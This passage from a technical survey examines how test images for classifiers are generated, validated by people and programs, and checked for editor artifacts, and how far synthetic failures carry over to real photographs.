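| Cost | High to set up, low per picture | Low to set up, higher per checked picture |
| Variety | Limited to the available meshes and scenes | Almost anything that words can describe |
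| Realism | Depends on the models, materials and lighting | Often photographic, with possible side effects |

The engine's advantage in control is greatest for viewpoint, distance and lighting. When Gemini edited the direction an object faced, the edits passed their checks only about half the time, whereas an engine turns an object by changing one number. Sarkar shows how a test can be distorted when one setting changes more than one factor. When a generator's "style" setting also changed object size, F for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1 and F for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6, so a tester who trusted the settings would have blamed style for errors that came partly from size. Sarkar caused this fault deliberately in a simple drawing program, but expects diffusion models to separate factors less well than engines do.

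Rendering each image takes little time. Smutny and Jones (2025) captured 80 screenshots a minute in Unreal Engine 4 for *The Effects of using created Synthetic images in Computer Vision training*. Finding good meshes and scenes beforehand takes most of the effort. Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 models and kept 30. The supply of models also varies by category. MAPS covers more than 80% of ImageNet's furniture, vehicle and musical instrument classes, but about 13% of its mammal classes and only 5 of its 118 dog breeds.

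Realism is the least settled point. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) favours generative models because early engine images had unnatural textures and lighting, and a later, more realistic simulator had fixed scenes. *PUG* favours game engines because generative models may ignore part of an instruction. Both criticisms are partly based on older tools.

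Testers often use pretrained classifiers to judge whether renders are good enough, as Smutny and Jones did with pictures of cats and dogs. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* removed objects that a classifier recognised in fewer than 10% of views, and 14,789 of 46,207 objects passed its filters. Such a rule is risky for a test set because, along with bad meshes, it removes good ones that the classifier fails to recognise, and those failures are genuine errors. Asking people to name the objects would avoid this.

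## Deciding whether a changed image still counts as a test

After a classifier's answer flips, the tester still has to check that the new image is valid and that its correct class is the same as the seed's. Skipping these checks can make a classifier look much worse than it is. Riccio and Tonella collected 500 flips on SVHN's house numbers, 100 from each of five generators, and had two people look at every image. Both people found 296 of the images valid, and 114 of those still showed the original digit. Counting every flip as an error would give more than four times the 114 confirmed errors. For one generator, only 4 of the 100 flips were confirmed errors.

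### How people judge the images

Riccio and Tonella's protocol is now common in this field, and Maryam and colleagues used a version of it to compare VAEs, GANs and diffusion models. Each person sees an image and picks the class it shows from a list. For digits, the list has the ten digits and "Not a handwritten digit". Choosing the last option marks the image as invalid, and choosing a digit other than the seed image's means the label has changed.

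ImageNet has too many classes to list, so Riccio and Tonella offered four options: the expected class, the class that the classifier had predicted, "Another real-world object" and "No real-world objects". Maryam and colleagues replaced the single predicted class with the eight most common ones, which makes it harder to guess the expected answer. Only "No real-world objects" counts as invalid, so a clear picture of something outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes still counts as valid. Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2024) were stricter with digits in *Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks*. They treated a readable 11 as invalid because the classifier has no such class.

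The assessors came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. Riccio and Tonella accepted only workers with an approval rate above 95%, and put one attention check, an image with an obvious answer, in each survey of about ten images. Someone clicking at random on a digit survey would pass the check one time in 11. Ten of the 11 options are digits, so two people clicking at random would agree that an image was valid 83% of the time. Careless answers therefore make images look more valid than they are, and make labels look less well preserved because a random click rarely matches the seed's digit.

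Two people agree on validity if both choose a class or both reject the image. They don't have to choose the same class. If one reads a digit as a 4 and the other as a 9, the image counts as valid, even though Riccio and Tonella themselves require that a human can label it confidently.

### Five generators and 220 assessors

Riccio and Tonella's 2022 study was the first to compare different kinds of test generator using both automated checks and human judgements. It involved 220 assessors and these five generators:

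- **DeepXplore** changes the lighting or covers parts of the image with blocks.
- **DLFuzz** adds faint noise.
- **SINVAD** searches a latent space.
- **Feature Perturbations** alters the output of a GAN's early layers.
- **DeepJanus** converts a digit into curves, moves their control points and draws the digit again.

Every seed image showed a 5 for the digit tasks and a pizza for ImageNet. Each generator supplied 100 flips per digit task and 20 for ImageNet, except DeepJanus, which can't handle ImageNet. In the table, "agreed" is the number of images on which both people gave the same verdict on validity.

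| Task | Generator | Agreed | Valid | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 93 | 75 | 69 |
| | DLFuzz | 99 | 99 | 98 |
| | SINVAD | 96 | 96 | 56 |
| | Feature Perturbations | 94 | 93 | 50 |
| | DeepJanus | 96 | 96 | 89 |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 68 | 52 | 41 |
| | DLFuzz | 73 | 70 | 35 |
| | SINVAD | 74 | 67 | 6 |
| | Feature Perturbations | 75 | 61 | 28 |
| | DeepJanus | 76 | 46 | 4 |
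| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 20 | 18 | 17 |
| | DLFuzz | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| | SINVAD | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| | Feature Perturbations | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A generator can produce valid images that often no longer match their original labels. On SVHN, SINVAD made 67 images that people recognised as house numbers, but only 6 of them still showed a 5. On MNIST, DeepXplore's lighting changes turned some images almost completely white or black, but the digits that remained readable usually kept their label.

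Half of DLFuzz's valid SVHN images lost their label, which is odd because faint noise shouldn't turn one digit into another. SVHN pictures are small and blurry, and some include parts of neighbouring digits, so people may have misread some of them even without the noise. Showing the same people the original seed images would reveal how much of the loss comes from the generators.

Validity rates also vary between studies of the same generator. People accepted all 96 of SINVAD's agreed MNIST images here, but only 52% of its MNIST images in the study by Zhang and colleagues. That study used seeds from all ten digits, a different classifier and four volunteers. So a tester can't apply a validity rate from an earlier paper to a new set of flips.

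### What happens to disputed images

Riccio and Tonella discarded every image if the two people judging it disagreed about whether it was valid. This removed 134 of the 500 SVHN images and half of SINVAD's 20 ImageNet images. Carelessness may explain some of these disagreements, but an image that one person calls a 5 and another calls a scribble is probably near the limit of what people can recognise. A search that stops as soon as the classifier's answer changes is likely to produce many such images, so discarding them removes much of the evidence about how the classifier behaves near the boundary.

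Leaving out disputed images also changes the percentages. Of the remaining SVHN images, 81% were valid. If the disputed images were counted, the share would be 59% if they were all invalid and 86% if they were all valid. Maryam and colleagues kept disputed images in the total, so their percentages look lower than Riccio and Tonella's even where people gave similar answers.

Zhang and colleagues had a third person settle each disagreement by majority vote. This keeps every image, but a 2–1 decision counts the same as a unanimous one. With more assessors, a tester could record the share of people who chose each class. An image that nine out of ten people call a 5 is much stronger evidence of an error than one that only six call a 5.

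### Similarity scores in place of people

Collecting human judgements is slow and expensive, so many studies use automatic scores instead. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists the Inception Score and FID among the measures that studies use. Both measure a whole set of images, so they can't show whether a changed prediction on one image is a genuine error.

LPIPS scores each image by how different it looks from its seed. In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) used it to measure naturalness when they compared SINVAD with DeepHunter, DeepFault and AdvGAN. DeepHunter applies many small changes, such as shifts in brightness or position, and DeepFault perturbs images to activate neurons that it associates with errors. AdvGAN trains a network that produces adversarial noise in one step.

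Each generator ran on ten groups of 100 correctly classified seed images per dataset. Each cell gives the share of seeds for which the generator found at least one flip, then the LPIPS. A lower LPIPS means the changed image looks more like its seed.

| Generator | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 71.4%, 0.45 | 72.0%, 0.23 | 34.0%, 0.22 |
| DeepFault | 1.0%, 0.17 | 90.0%, 0.61 | 42.6%, 0.44 |
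| AdvGAN | 99.1%, 0.12 | 83.8%, 0.29 | 32.0%, 0.30 |
| SINVAD | 89.0%, 0.29 | 52.3%, 0.56 | 100%, 0.94 |

SINVAD's 100% on ImageNet is the highest fault-finding rate for that dataset but also the least useful result. Its VAE couldn't handle the larger images and produced invalid pictures, some completely black, so the changed predictions are no evidence about the classifier's mistakes. The problem is more the VAE than the search, because Riccio and Tonella got at least some recognisable pizzas when they ran SINVAD with a powerful GAN.

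Mzoughi and colleagues conclude that generators that find more faults tend to make less natural images. The ImageNet results broadly support this, but on MNIST, AdvGAN found the most faults and had the best LPIPS score.

DeepHunter's figures also depend on whether one counts seeds or generated images. It found a flip for 34% of ImageNet seeds, but only 2.3% of the images it generated were flips, because it made many attempts per seed.

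LPIPS would have exposed the black images, but like a distance in pixels, it can't show whether an edit has changed the label.

### Automated validators

A validator is a program that accepts or rejects each image. Most validators learn what the classifier's training images look like and reject anything too different.

**Reconstruction error.** A VAE trained on the classifier's own training images usually reconstructs similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. DAIV and SelfOracle both use this property but set the rejection threshold differently.

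*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) introduces DAIV. DAIV's decoder gives an average and a spread for every pixel, and DAIV calculates how well the image fits them. To set a threshold for this fit, the tester supplies a set of images that don't belong to the task, such as pictures of clothes for a digit classifier, and DAIV uses the threshold that best separates them from a set of images that do.

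SelfOracle needs no second set. It fits a gamma distribution to the VAE's errors on the training images, and the tester chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms. Riccio and Tonella chose 0.01%, at which SelfOracle should reject about one ordinary image in 10,000.

They compared both validators with the human verdicts. Their counts also show what a program would score if it called every image valid.

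| Task | Validator | Invalid images rejected | Valid images rejected | Agreement with people | Always "valid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DAIV | 0 of 19 | 138 of 459 | 67% | 96% |
| | SelfOracle | 0 of 19 | 60 of 459 | 83% | 96% |
| SVHN | DAIV | 40 of 70 | 78 of 296 | 70% | 81% |
| | SelfOracle | 29 of 70 | 47 of 296 | 76% | 81% |
| ImageNet | Both | 0 of 6 | 0 of 64 | 91% | 91% |

Neither validator matched human judgement better than accepting every image would have on any task, although Riccio and Tonella describe the validators' average agreement of 78% as a good match. On MNIST, people had accepted every image that the validators rejected. On SVHN, all 29 of SelfOracle's correct rejections were images from DeepJanus, but it rejected 75 of the 76 DeepJanus images, including all 46 that people could read.

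The validators agreed with people about images from some generators. On MNIST, DAIV and SelfOracle each matched at least 90% of human verdicts for SINVAD, Feature Perturbations and DeepJanus, whose digits have the same plain black background as the training images. DeepXplore's images often have a grey background, which raises the reconstruction error but doesn't stop people reading the digit. On these images, agreement was 11% for DAIV and 16% for SelfOracle. ImageNet causes the opposite problem, because its photographs contain so many textures and shapes that the VAE learns to rebuild almost anything, including meaningless patchworks of familiar textures.

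These results suggest that an earlier count of invalid images may be too high. Using DAIV, Dola and colleagues found that three generators made many invalid images, which inflated coverage, a measure of how much of a network a test set activates. Those generators altered pixels directly. On MNIST, this is the kind of generator for which DAIV later rejected the most images that people accepted.

**Distance in feature space.** DeepSVDD trains a network φ to turn ordinary images into lists of numbers that lie close to a central point c. It accepts an image x if

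‖φ(x) − c‖ ≤ r

where r is the radius of a sphere around c. The usual setting lets up to 10% of the training images fall outside the sphere. DeepKNN, a related method, measures the distance to one of the image's nearest neighbours in the training set, such as the 50th nearest.

Features can capture more of an image's meaning than pixels do, but drawing a single sphere around the features of valid images works poorly for ImageNet, because photographs of different things, such as pizzas and buses, form separate clusters. A small sphere excludes many valid images, and a large one includes invalid ones.

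Zhang and colleagues tested four validators on MNIST and on photographs taken from a car. DeepKNN had the best average agreement with people on MNIST, at 72%, and DeepSVDD had the best on the driving images, at 77%. Calling every image valid would have scored 84% on MNIST and 75% on the driving images.

Building the validators' scores into the generators directed the search toward images that were both misclassified and close to the training data. The share of images that people found valid rose by 2 to 10 percentage points for four of the eight combinations of generator and dataset, and stayed the same for the others. The method works only for generators that use gradients.

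A **prompted multimodal model**, which reads both text and images, can take a picture and a written definition of validity and answer "valid" or "invalid". It needs no labelled examples. When researchers included some in the prompt, the models tended to repeat the examples' labels regardless of what the new image showed.

In *DEEPNAQQAL*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) trained a validator directly on people's judgements of whether images were valid. They took VGG16, a network already trained on ImageNet, replaced its last layers with new ones that output "valid" or "invalid", and trained only the new layers.

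The training examples came from Riccio and Tonella's digits and a new set of 480 ImageNet flips, which 96 people judged. Invalid images were scarce, so the program made slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured copies until each generator had at least 100 valid and 100 invalid examples. It kept a copy only if the classifier still got it wrong. If a generator had no images of one kind, the program could not make copies of that kind.

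### How well DeepNaqqal matches people

The table shows how often each validator agreed with people on images held back from training, as a percentage.

| Validator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal | 98.0 | 85.9 | 96.1 |
| DAIV | 67.7 | 70.1 | 94.7 |
| SelfOracle | 83.4 | 75.9 | 93.9 |
| DeepSVDD | 82.6 | 79.2 | 68.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.2 | 75.2 | 92.2 |
| GPT-4o | 77.7 | 68.2 | 89.6 |
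| LLaVA | 66.7 | 61.0 | 86.7 |
| *Always "valid"* | *96.0* | *80.9* | *about 95* |

The ImageNet figure in the last row is an estimate, because the paper doesn't give the share of valid images in its larger set. DAIV accepted every ImageNet image in the 2022 study. If it also accepted every image in the larger set, its 94.7% is also the share of valid images in that set.

DeepNaqqal is the only validator that does better on all three tasks than simply calling every image valid. Its lead is about five points on SVHN, two on MNIST and perhaps one on ImageNet. The MNIST test set had roughly 140 images, so two points there means about three images. The lead also depends on the large pretrained network. A version built on a smaller SVHN classifier scored 76.9%, which is lower than the score for calling every image valid.

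GPT-5.1 scored low on digits partly because it was strict. It agreed with people on only 26.3% of the MNIST images from DLFuzz, all of which people had accepted. The tasks also differed, since people chose which digit they saw, while the model judged whether the image was a plausible handwritten digit. A noisy 5 may be easy to read but still look implausible. Asking the model to name the digit would make the comparison fairer. GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

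A tester using a new generator does not yet have human judgments of its images. To simulate this, Maryam and colleagues trained DeepNaqqal on all the generators but one and tested it on the one left out. The table compares DeepNaqqal's accuracy with the share of valid images from each generator.

| Generator left out | MNIST: DeepNaqqal | MNIST: always "valid" | SVHN: DeepNaqqal | SVHN: always "valid" |
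|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 84.3 | 80.6 | 86.8 | 76.5 |
| DLFuzz | 100 | 100 | 84.9 | 95.9 |
| SINVAD | 97.9 | 100 | 82.6 | 90.5 |
| Feature Perturbations | 98.9 | 98.9 | 81.7 | 81.3 |
| DeepJanus | 98.8 | 100 | 73.7 | 60.5 |
| *Average* | *96.0* | *95.9* | *81.9* | *81.0* |

On average, DeepNaqqal has almost no lead left. It still helps with generators that make many invalid images, such as DeepXplore and, on SVHN, DeepJanus, but it rejects too many valid SVHN images from DLFuzz and SINVAD. On ImageNet it averaged 92.9% for unseen generators, between DAIV's 93.9% and GPT-5.1's 92.0%.

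Collecting a few human judgments of the new generator's images seems better. Maryam and colleagues trained a separate validator for each SVHN generator, using only about 50 of that generator's images before adding copies, and the validators averaged 90.0% accuracy.

*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) presents HiL-TV, a method that uses a program to select which images need a person to label them. The program compares each changed image with its original using 13 measures of similarity. From these, a small classifier predicts whether the changed image is still a valid test and gives a confidence level. The program accepts the confident predictions, and a person labels a random batch of the remaining images. The program then retrains the classifier and repeats the process until every image has been accepted or labelled.

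HiL-TV averaged 97% accuracy in tests on a public dataset and on photographs of power-grid equipment with artificial fog, rain and snow, at least 12.9% better than two earlier methods given the same amount of human work. The extra rounds of human labelling accounted for 7.5% of that. But people must first judge part of the set, and nobody checks the method's confident verdicts, even when they are wrong.

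### Checking the label

None of the validators in the DeepNaqqal comparison checks whether the original label still applies. They evaluate the changed image without that label, so a 5 that has turned into a clear 6 passes. HiL-TV compares the changed image with its original, but reports only whether the change is acceptable.

SINVAD's SVHN images show that a validity check alone can achieve little. People agreed on 74 images, of which 6 were genuine errors and 7 were invalid. A perfect validator would remove the 7 invalid images, but this would raise the share of genuine errors only from 8% (6 of 74) to 9% (6 of 67).

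Checking a label requires knowing what the image is supposed to show. LANCE's text filter rejects risky wording before the edit, but it doesn't check the resulting image. *SafeFix* (2025), a method that generates extra training images to repair a classifier, uses a vision-language model to answer yes/no questions about whether the edited attribute has its intended value and whether the object still has its original label. The program keeps the image only if every answer is yes. A question that names the expected class may encourage a yes, so having the model choose the class from a list, as people do in Riccio and Tonella's protocol, would be a stricter test.

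*VLTest* (2026) looks for errors in vision-language models and uses a vision-language model as the judge. The judge receives the seed, the seed's correct answers and the changed input. It then chooses one of four verdicts: the answer is preserved, the answer has changed, the input is invalid, or the judge abstains. A separate call checks the tested model's output. VLTest counts a failure only if the first verdict is "preserved" and the second is "incorrect".

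The judge decides the right answer without access to the tested model's output, and it is never given the method that made the image. VLTest also runs the check on seeds that the generator has reconstructed without an intended change, which can reveal labels lost in reconstruction.

An automated judge may share the weaknesses of the model under test. If both rely on green leaves to recognise a howler monkey, the judge may reject an image with orange leaves as no longer showing one, and the tester will discard a genuine error. The remaining errors will then be mostly ones the judge doesn't share. Human labels on a sample that includes rejected images would show how often this happens.

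A random sample can also correct the total when there are too many flips to check. Suppose a search produces 2,000 flips and people label a random 200 of them. If 60 are genuine errors, the best estimate for the whole set is 600, with a 95% confidence interval from about 470 to 730. This is a much better count than 2,000, though it doesn't identify the genuine errors outside the sample.

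## Traces the generator leaves behind

An edited image can pass the checks for validity and label and still mislead a tester about why the classifier failed. It differs from its seed by the intended change and by any unintended changes the editor made. If a classifier stops recognising a howler monkey after an editor turns the leaves orange, the cause may be the orange leaves or some fur that the editor slightly smeared by accident. The classifier is wrong in both cases, since people still see a howler monkey. But if the smeared fur caused the error, adding photographs of autumn forests to the training set won't help, and smears of that kind may never occur in a real photograph.

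### Where the traces come from

Most current editors work in the latent space of a VAE, so a photograph passes through an encoder and a decoder even if nothing is edited. Each pass loses some detail and shifts the colours a little. In *Déjà-VAE*, Libman, Ehrlich and colleagues (2026) passed 179 images repeatedly through the VAE of Stable Diffusion 1.5 without editing them. Between the 5th and the 25th pass, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how closely the pixels match the original, fell by 12.5 decibels, equivalent to about an 18-fold increase in squared error.

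Inpainting uses a diffusion model to redraw only a masked area of an image, but the model's decoder re-renders the whole picture, which faintly changes fine texture everywhere. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) reports that when researchers copied the original pixels back outside the mask, the accuracy of 14 detectors of AI-edited images and two commercial services fell towards chance. These tools had mostly been detecting the decoder's trace rather than the new content.

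CLEAR also pastes back original pixels, but an edit may extend past the permitted region, and pasting then cuts it off. *ConserveEdit* (2026) shows two examples of this, a hat with its top missing and a tree that looks stuck onto the sky.

The editing model also makes changes that weren't requested. Libman and colleagues ran 120 images through the editor FLUX.2 [klein] ten times in a row, each time with the instruction to keep the image unchanged. The average LPIPS between the first and last versions was 0.41. When they passed the latent code directly from one turn to the next, with no decoding in between, the average was still 0.34, so most of the drift came from the editing model rather than the VAE. The drift should be much smaller in a test with a single edit, but methods such as V-CECE, which edit the same picture several times, are more exposed to it.

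Some unrequested changes are large enough to see. In *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026), a model compares each edited image with its instruction and lists the requested changes that are missing and the visible changes that nobody requested. This helps find a moved lamp or a new shirt, but not a trace too faint to see.

Generators also tend to make unusual scenes more familiar. In *Fine-grained Image Editing by Pixel-wise Guidance Using Diffusion Models* (2022), a GAN reconstructed simple portraits well but failed on a microphone and on face paint, which were rare in its training data. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* used Gemini to make pictures that break expectations, such as animals with the wrong number of legs. The low pass rates for Gemini's edits of number and position are consistent with this tendency,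 although annotators also rejected pictures that were ambiguous or badly drawn. The tendency can hide a classifier's errors during testing, because an editor that restores the usual surroundings may also restore the cues the classifier depends on.

### Telling real pictures from generated ones

People may overlook these traces, but a neural network can learn to find them. In *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024), You, Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary image classifiers to separate real photographs from generated ones. The study appeared at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2025. For ImageNet, they used 100,000 photographs for training and 50,000 for testing, and matched each set with an equal number of images from a diffusion model trained on ImageNet.

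| Real images | Generator | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | EDM | 96.3% | 98.4% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet, 256 pixels | U-ViT-H/2 | 99.95% | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| ImageNet, 512 pixels | EDM2-XXL | 99.7% | 86.4% | 95.2% |
| None: two sets from one generator | U-ViT | 50.8% | 50.2% | 50.6% |

The last row is a control. With nothing to distinguish the two sets, the classifiers could only guess.

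The traces were present throughout the images. ResNet-50 was still right 99.8% of the time when given only the central 16 × 16 pixels. Its accuracy fell only when a filter removed everything except the broadest patterns of light and dark. The generator had apparently learned the overall layout of photographs better than their fine texture.

Nineteen graduate students with experience in machine learning tried the same kind of task on 32 pairs of images. The classifiers did much better than the students at finding the real photograph. When the students had to tell the output of U-ViT from that of DiT, another diffusion model, their accuracy was close to chance, while ResNet-50 was 99.7% accurate.

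A tester therefore can't assume that a realistic-looking edit won't affect a classifier. But the study doesn't show that an animal classifier would react to the traces, because You and colleagues trained their networks specifically to find them. In an experiment closer to ordinary use, they took MAE, a network that had learned from ImageNet photographs without labels, kept its features fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top. It separated ImageNet photographs from generated images with 91.7% accuracy, so features learned for another purpose already differed between the two. Another such network, MoCo v3, reached 77.4%. These images were also generated from scratch, whereas an edited photograph may keep much of its original texture. To find out how much the traces matter in a particular test, the tester has to measure their effect on the classifier's answers.

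### The no-op edit

For a no-op edit, the tester gives a photograph to the same editor, tells it to change nothing, and runs the classifier on the result. Any loss of accuracy comes from the editor.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) used an early version of this control in *ImageNet-E*. They used a diffusion model to make the backgrounds of 4,352 animal photographs more complex while keeping each animal in place. For the control, they added noise to the photographs and removed it again, with the guidance towards complexity set to zero. The table gives the percentage points of accuracy lost in each case.

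| Classifier | Accuracy on originals | Lost after no-op | Lost after complex background |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.7% | 2.0 | 13.4 |
| ViT-B | 95.4% | 0.8 | 8.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 96.4% | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| CLIP, without extra training | 80.0% | 4.9 | 15.3 |

The no-op loss was about 15% of the loss from the complex background for ResNet-50, but almost a third for CLIP. Li and colleagues call it negligible, which is reasonable for ResNet-50 but not for CLIP, so a tester should run the control on every classifier. The loss also depends on the editor, since ResNet-50 lost no accuracy on LANCE's rebuilt photographs.

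*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, from September 2026, applied the control to an editor that follows written instructions. It tested Qwen3.5-9B, which had to decide whether a picture supported a sentence, contradicted it or left it open. Qwen-Image-Edit edited each of 500 photographs twice, once with an instruction to remove an object and once with an instruction to preserve everything. The shift in the table is half the sum of the absolute changes in the three answers' probabilities, so it ranges from 0, when the probabilities are identical, to 1.

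| | No-op | Object removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers first: flips | 3.6% | 9.4% |
| Model answers first: average shift | 0.035 | 0.096 |
| Model reasons first: flips | 8.0% | 13.8% |
| Model reasons first: average shift | 0.079 | 0.138 |

Removing an object had a clearly larger effect than the no-op, and the paper concludes that the editor's traces alone can't explain the results. But the no-op flips are too common to ignore. When the model reasoned first, the flip rate was 13.8% after object removal and 8.0% after the no-op, a difference of 5.8 points. Attributing every flip to the missing object would therefore more than double its estimated effect.

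Some of the no-op flips may not be caused by the editor. A model that writes out its reasoning can answer differently on two runs with the same picture if its wording varies at random. Running it twice on the untouched photographs would show how often that happens. The paper also warns that its control applies to the whole set of images and can't prove that any single edit is free of artifacts.

### Giving both sides the same traces

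Testers can also regenerate the unedited images, so that both sets come from the same generator. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, the researchers instructed Gemini to reproduce the scenes in ordinary photographs, then compared these copies with Gemini's edited versions. Both sets went through the same human checks and reduction in size.

The vision-language model Qwen3-VL 32B correctly named the position of one object relative to another in 83.2% of the regenerated ordinary scenes and 41.2% of the edited, unusual ones. Gemini made both sets, so its general style is unlikely to explain the 42-point gap. The two sets aren't perfectly matched, because Gemini made the unusual scenes by editing the regenerated ones, which means they went through it twice and the ordinary scenes once. Regeneration also replaces the real photographs, so the 83.2%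 doesn't measure how well Qwen3-VL handles them.

Another difficulty is that a no-op usually changes a picture less than a real edit does. In *What Generation Knows*, Ru, Lian and colleagues (2026) took 2,084 pairs of images that differed in one detail and made a control image for each pair, with an equally large average change in pixel values in the same region but no change in meaning. They used these controls to study the internal features of models that both interpret and generate images. A tester could also use them to check whether a classifier reacts to an edit's meaning or just to its size.

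File handling can leave traces too. A seed photograph saved as a compressed JPEG differs from an edited version saved without compression, even apart from the edit. In *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement*, Uluirmak and Kurban (2026) stored each photograph and all its edited versions in the same format at the same quality. They also made a separate control for each kind of processing, such as resizing, colour matching or a pass through a diffusion model's autoencoder. One detector of AI-generated images flagged most of the genuine photographs that had only been through the autoencoder.

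### Subtracting the editor's effect

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier is 90% accurate on 100 original photographs, 84% accurate after a no-op edit and 70% accurate after the real edit:

editor's effect = 90 − 84 = 6 points

content's effect = 84 − 70 = 14 points

So 14 of the 20 points lost come from the content of the edit. If the edit changed the correct label of some images, part of that 14-point drop does not reflect errors.

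The totals conceal what happened to individual photographs. These invented counts are consistent with them:

| | Right after real edit | Wrong after real edit |
|---|---|---|
| Right after no-op | 66 | 18 |
| Wrong after no-op | 4 | 12 |

The 14-point difference is the 18 photographs that failed only after the real edit minus the 4 that failed only after the no-op. Those 18 are the best ones to check for failures caused by the content. With only 100 photographs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 5 to 23 points.

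The subtraction works only if the real edit leaves the same traces as the no-op, and often it doesn't. Classifier-free guidance, for example, magnifies inversion errors, and *LEDITS++* (2023) notes that edits need this guidance but plain reconstruction does not. A no-op without it would leave weaker traces than the real edit. If the real edit's traces accounted for 12 points of the 20-point drop instead of 6, the content would account for only 8.

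The two effects may also combine. In LANCE's swimming pool photograph, the yellow cap removed most of the model's margin but did not change its prediction. A trace too weak to change the prediction on the original photograph could be enough to change it on the edited one. That failure would depend on both the new colour and the trace, but the subtraction counts it as entirely due to the content.

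A search that follows the classifier's scores also selects the most damaging traces. A genetic search, for example, may try thousands of images and keep whichever fools the classifier. A single no-op per photograph is therefore a poor comparison. A fairer control would make as many no-op versions as the search tried images, each with different random noise, and keep the one with the lowest margin.

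No-op edits can help to remove traces as well as measure them. Libman and colleagues recorded how much an editor changes each part of the latent code when told to change nothing. After a real edit, their program reverses changes small enough to be drift and keeps the larger ones. Together with a modified VAE, this reduced the LPIPS after ten no-op turns from 0.41 to 0.16. However, it also weakened all six whole-picture edits they tried and almost completely undid a change of style. This makes the correction unsuitable for tests that turn a photograph into a painting or change the weather.

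### What realism scores overlook

Researchers often cite automatic scores as evidence that their edited images are realistic. None of the four most common scores measures whether a scene is physically possible. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Score | What it compares | An implausible image that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| FID | Features of two whole sets of images | A dog with five legs among 1,000 good pictures |
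| SSIM (structural similarity) | Brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the image and its seed | A table with a cup removed but its shadow still there |
| LPIPS | Network features at each position in the image and its seed | A street with a distant adult no taller than a car's wheel |
| CLIP similarity | The image and a written description | "A woman holding an umbrella", with six fingers on her hand |

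FID treats the features of each set as a bell-shaped cloud with an average μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together:

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

One image of a five-legged dog barely changes an average over 1,000 images. FID can also fail to reflect differences that affect the whole set. U-ViT and DiT had almost the same FID, 2.29 and 2.27, yet ResNet-50 told their images apart with 99.7% accuracy. The smallest and largest versions of the generator EDM2 had FIDs further apart, 2.91 and 1.81, but two of the three classifiers that You and colleagues trained could tell their images apart only 57% to 60% of the time. Li and colleagues cite an FID of 15.6 for their random backgrounds, against 35.0 for an older collection of pasted ones, which is fair evidence that their set is closer to ImageNet overall.

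SSIM and LPIPS measure closeness to the seed, so a small but absurd mistake costs little because it affects few positions.

CLIP similarity roughly measures whether the requested things are present, but it is not very sensitive to how they relate to each other. Filtering by it can also reject good edits. *ConserveEdit* used a CLIP-based score to decide whether an edit had made progress, and shows several edits that followed the instruction but scored below the threshold.

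Programs have had limited success at finding artifacts. *EditInspector* (2025) tested its own method and GPT-4o on significant artifacts. Its method reached a balanced accuracy of 64% and GPT-4o reached 65.7%, where guessing gives 50%. The two made different mistakes, so always choosing the better verdict would have given 86.8%, but nobody can know in advance which one that is. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o.

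One part of that method reports an artifact when a recognition model's confidence in an object near the edit falls by more than 4%. A harmless change of background could cause the same fall, so this part has the same drawback as a judge that shares the classifier's weaknesses.

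## What a synthetic failure says about real photographs

An error found by editing a photograph is still an error on a synthetic picture, even when people confirm it and a no-op edit makes the editor an unlikely cause. If a classifier labels a howler monkey among orange leaves "gorilla", a tester could claim that the classifier got that picture wrong, that it is weak on real autumn photographs, or that it has a particular error rate in everyday use. Each claim is stronger than the one before it and needs different evidence.

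| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The classifier misreads this image. | People agree that the image is valid and still shows a howler monkey. |
| It tends to misread real howler monkeys among orange leaves. | Real photographs with orange leaves, and similar ones with green leaves |
| It misreads 5% of the photographs it receives in use. | A random sample of those photographs, or the error rate under each condition and how often each condition occurs |

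The photographs with green leaves are needed for comparison because the classifier may misread howler monkeys in any surroundings. Suppose its true error rate is 10% with green leaves and 30% with orange ones. A tester would need about 60 photographs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That many photographs of a rare scene can be hard to find, which is often why testers generate images.

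Some of the best evidence on how well synthetic results carry over comes from drone images, driving tests and rendered objects.

### Drone images

In *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) checked whether the model that does best on synthetic images also does best on real ones. They first tested four models on detecting debris on roads. They used an image generator to add debris to real drone pictures, and people checked the results and marked each piece of debris. The test had 76 real images and 200 synthetic ones. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed objects and false detections.

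| Model | F1, real | F1, synthetic | False detections per image, real | False detections per image, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.742 | 0.667 | 0.26 | 1.22 |
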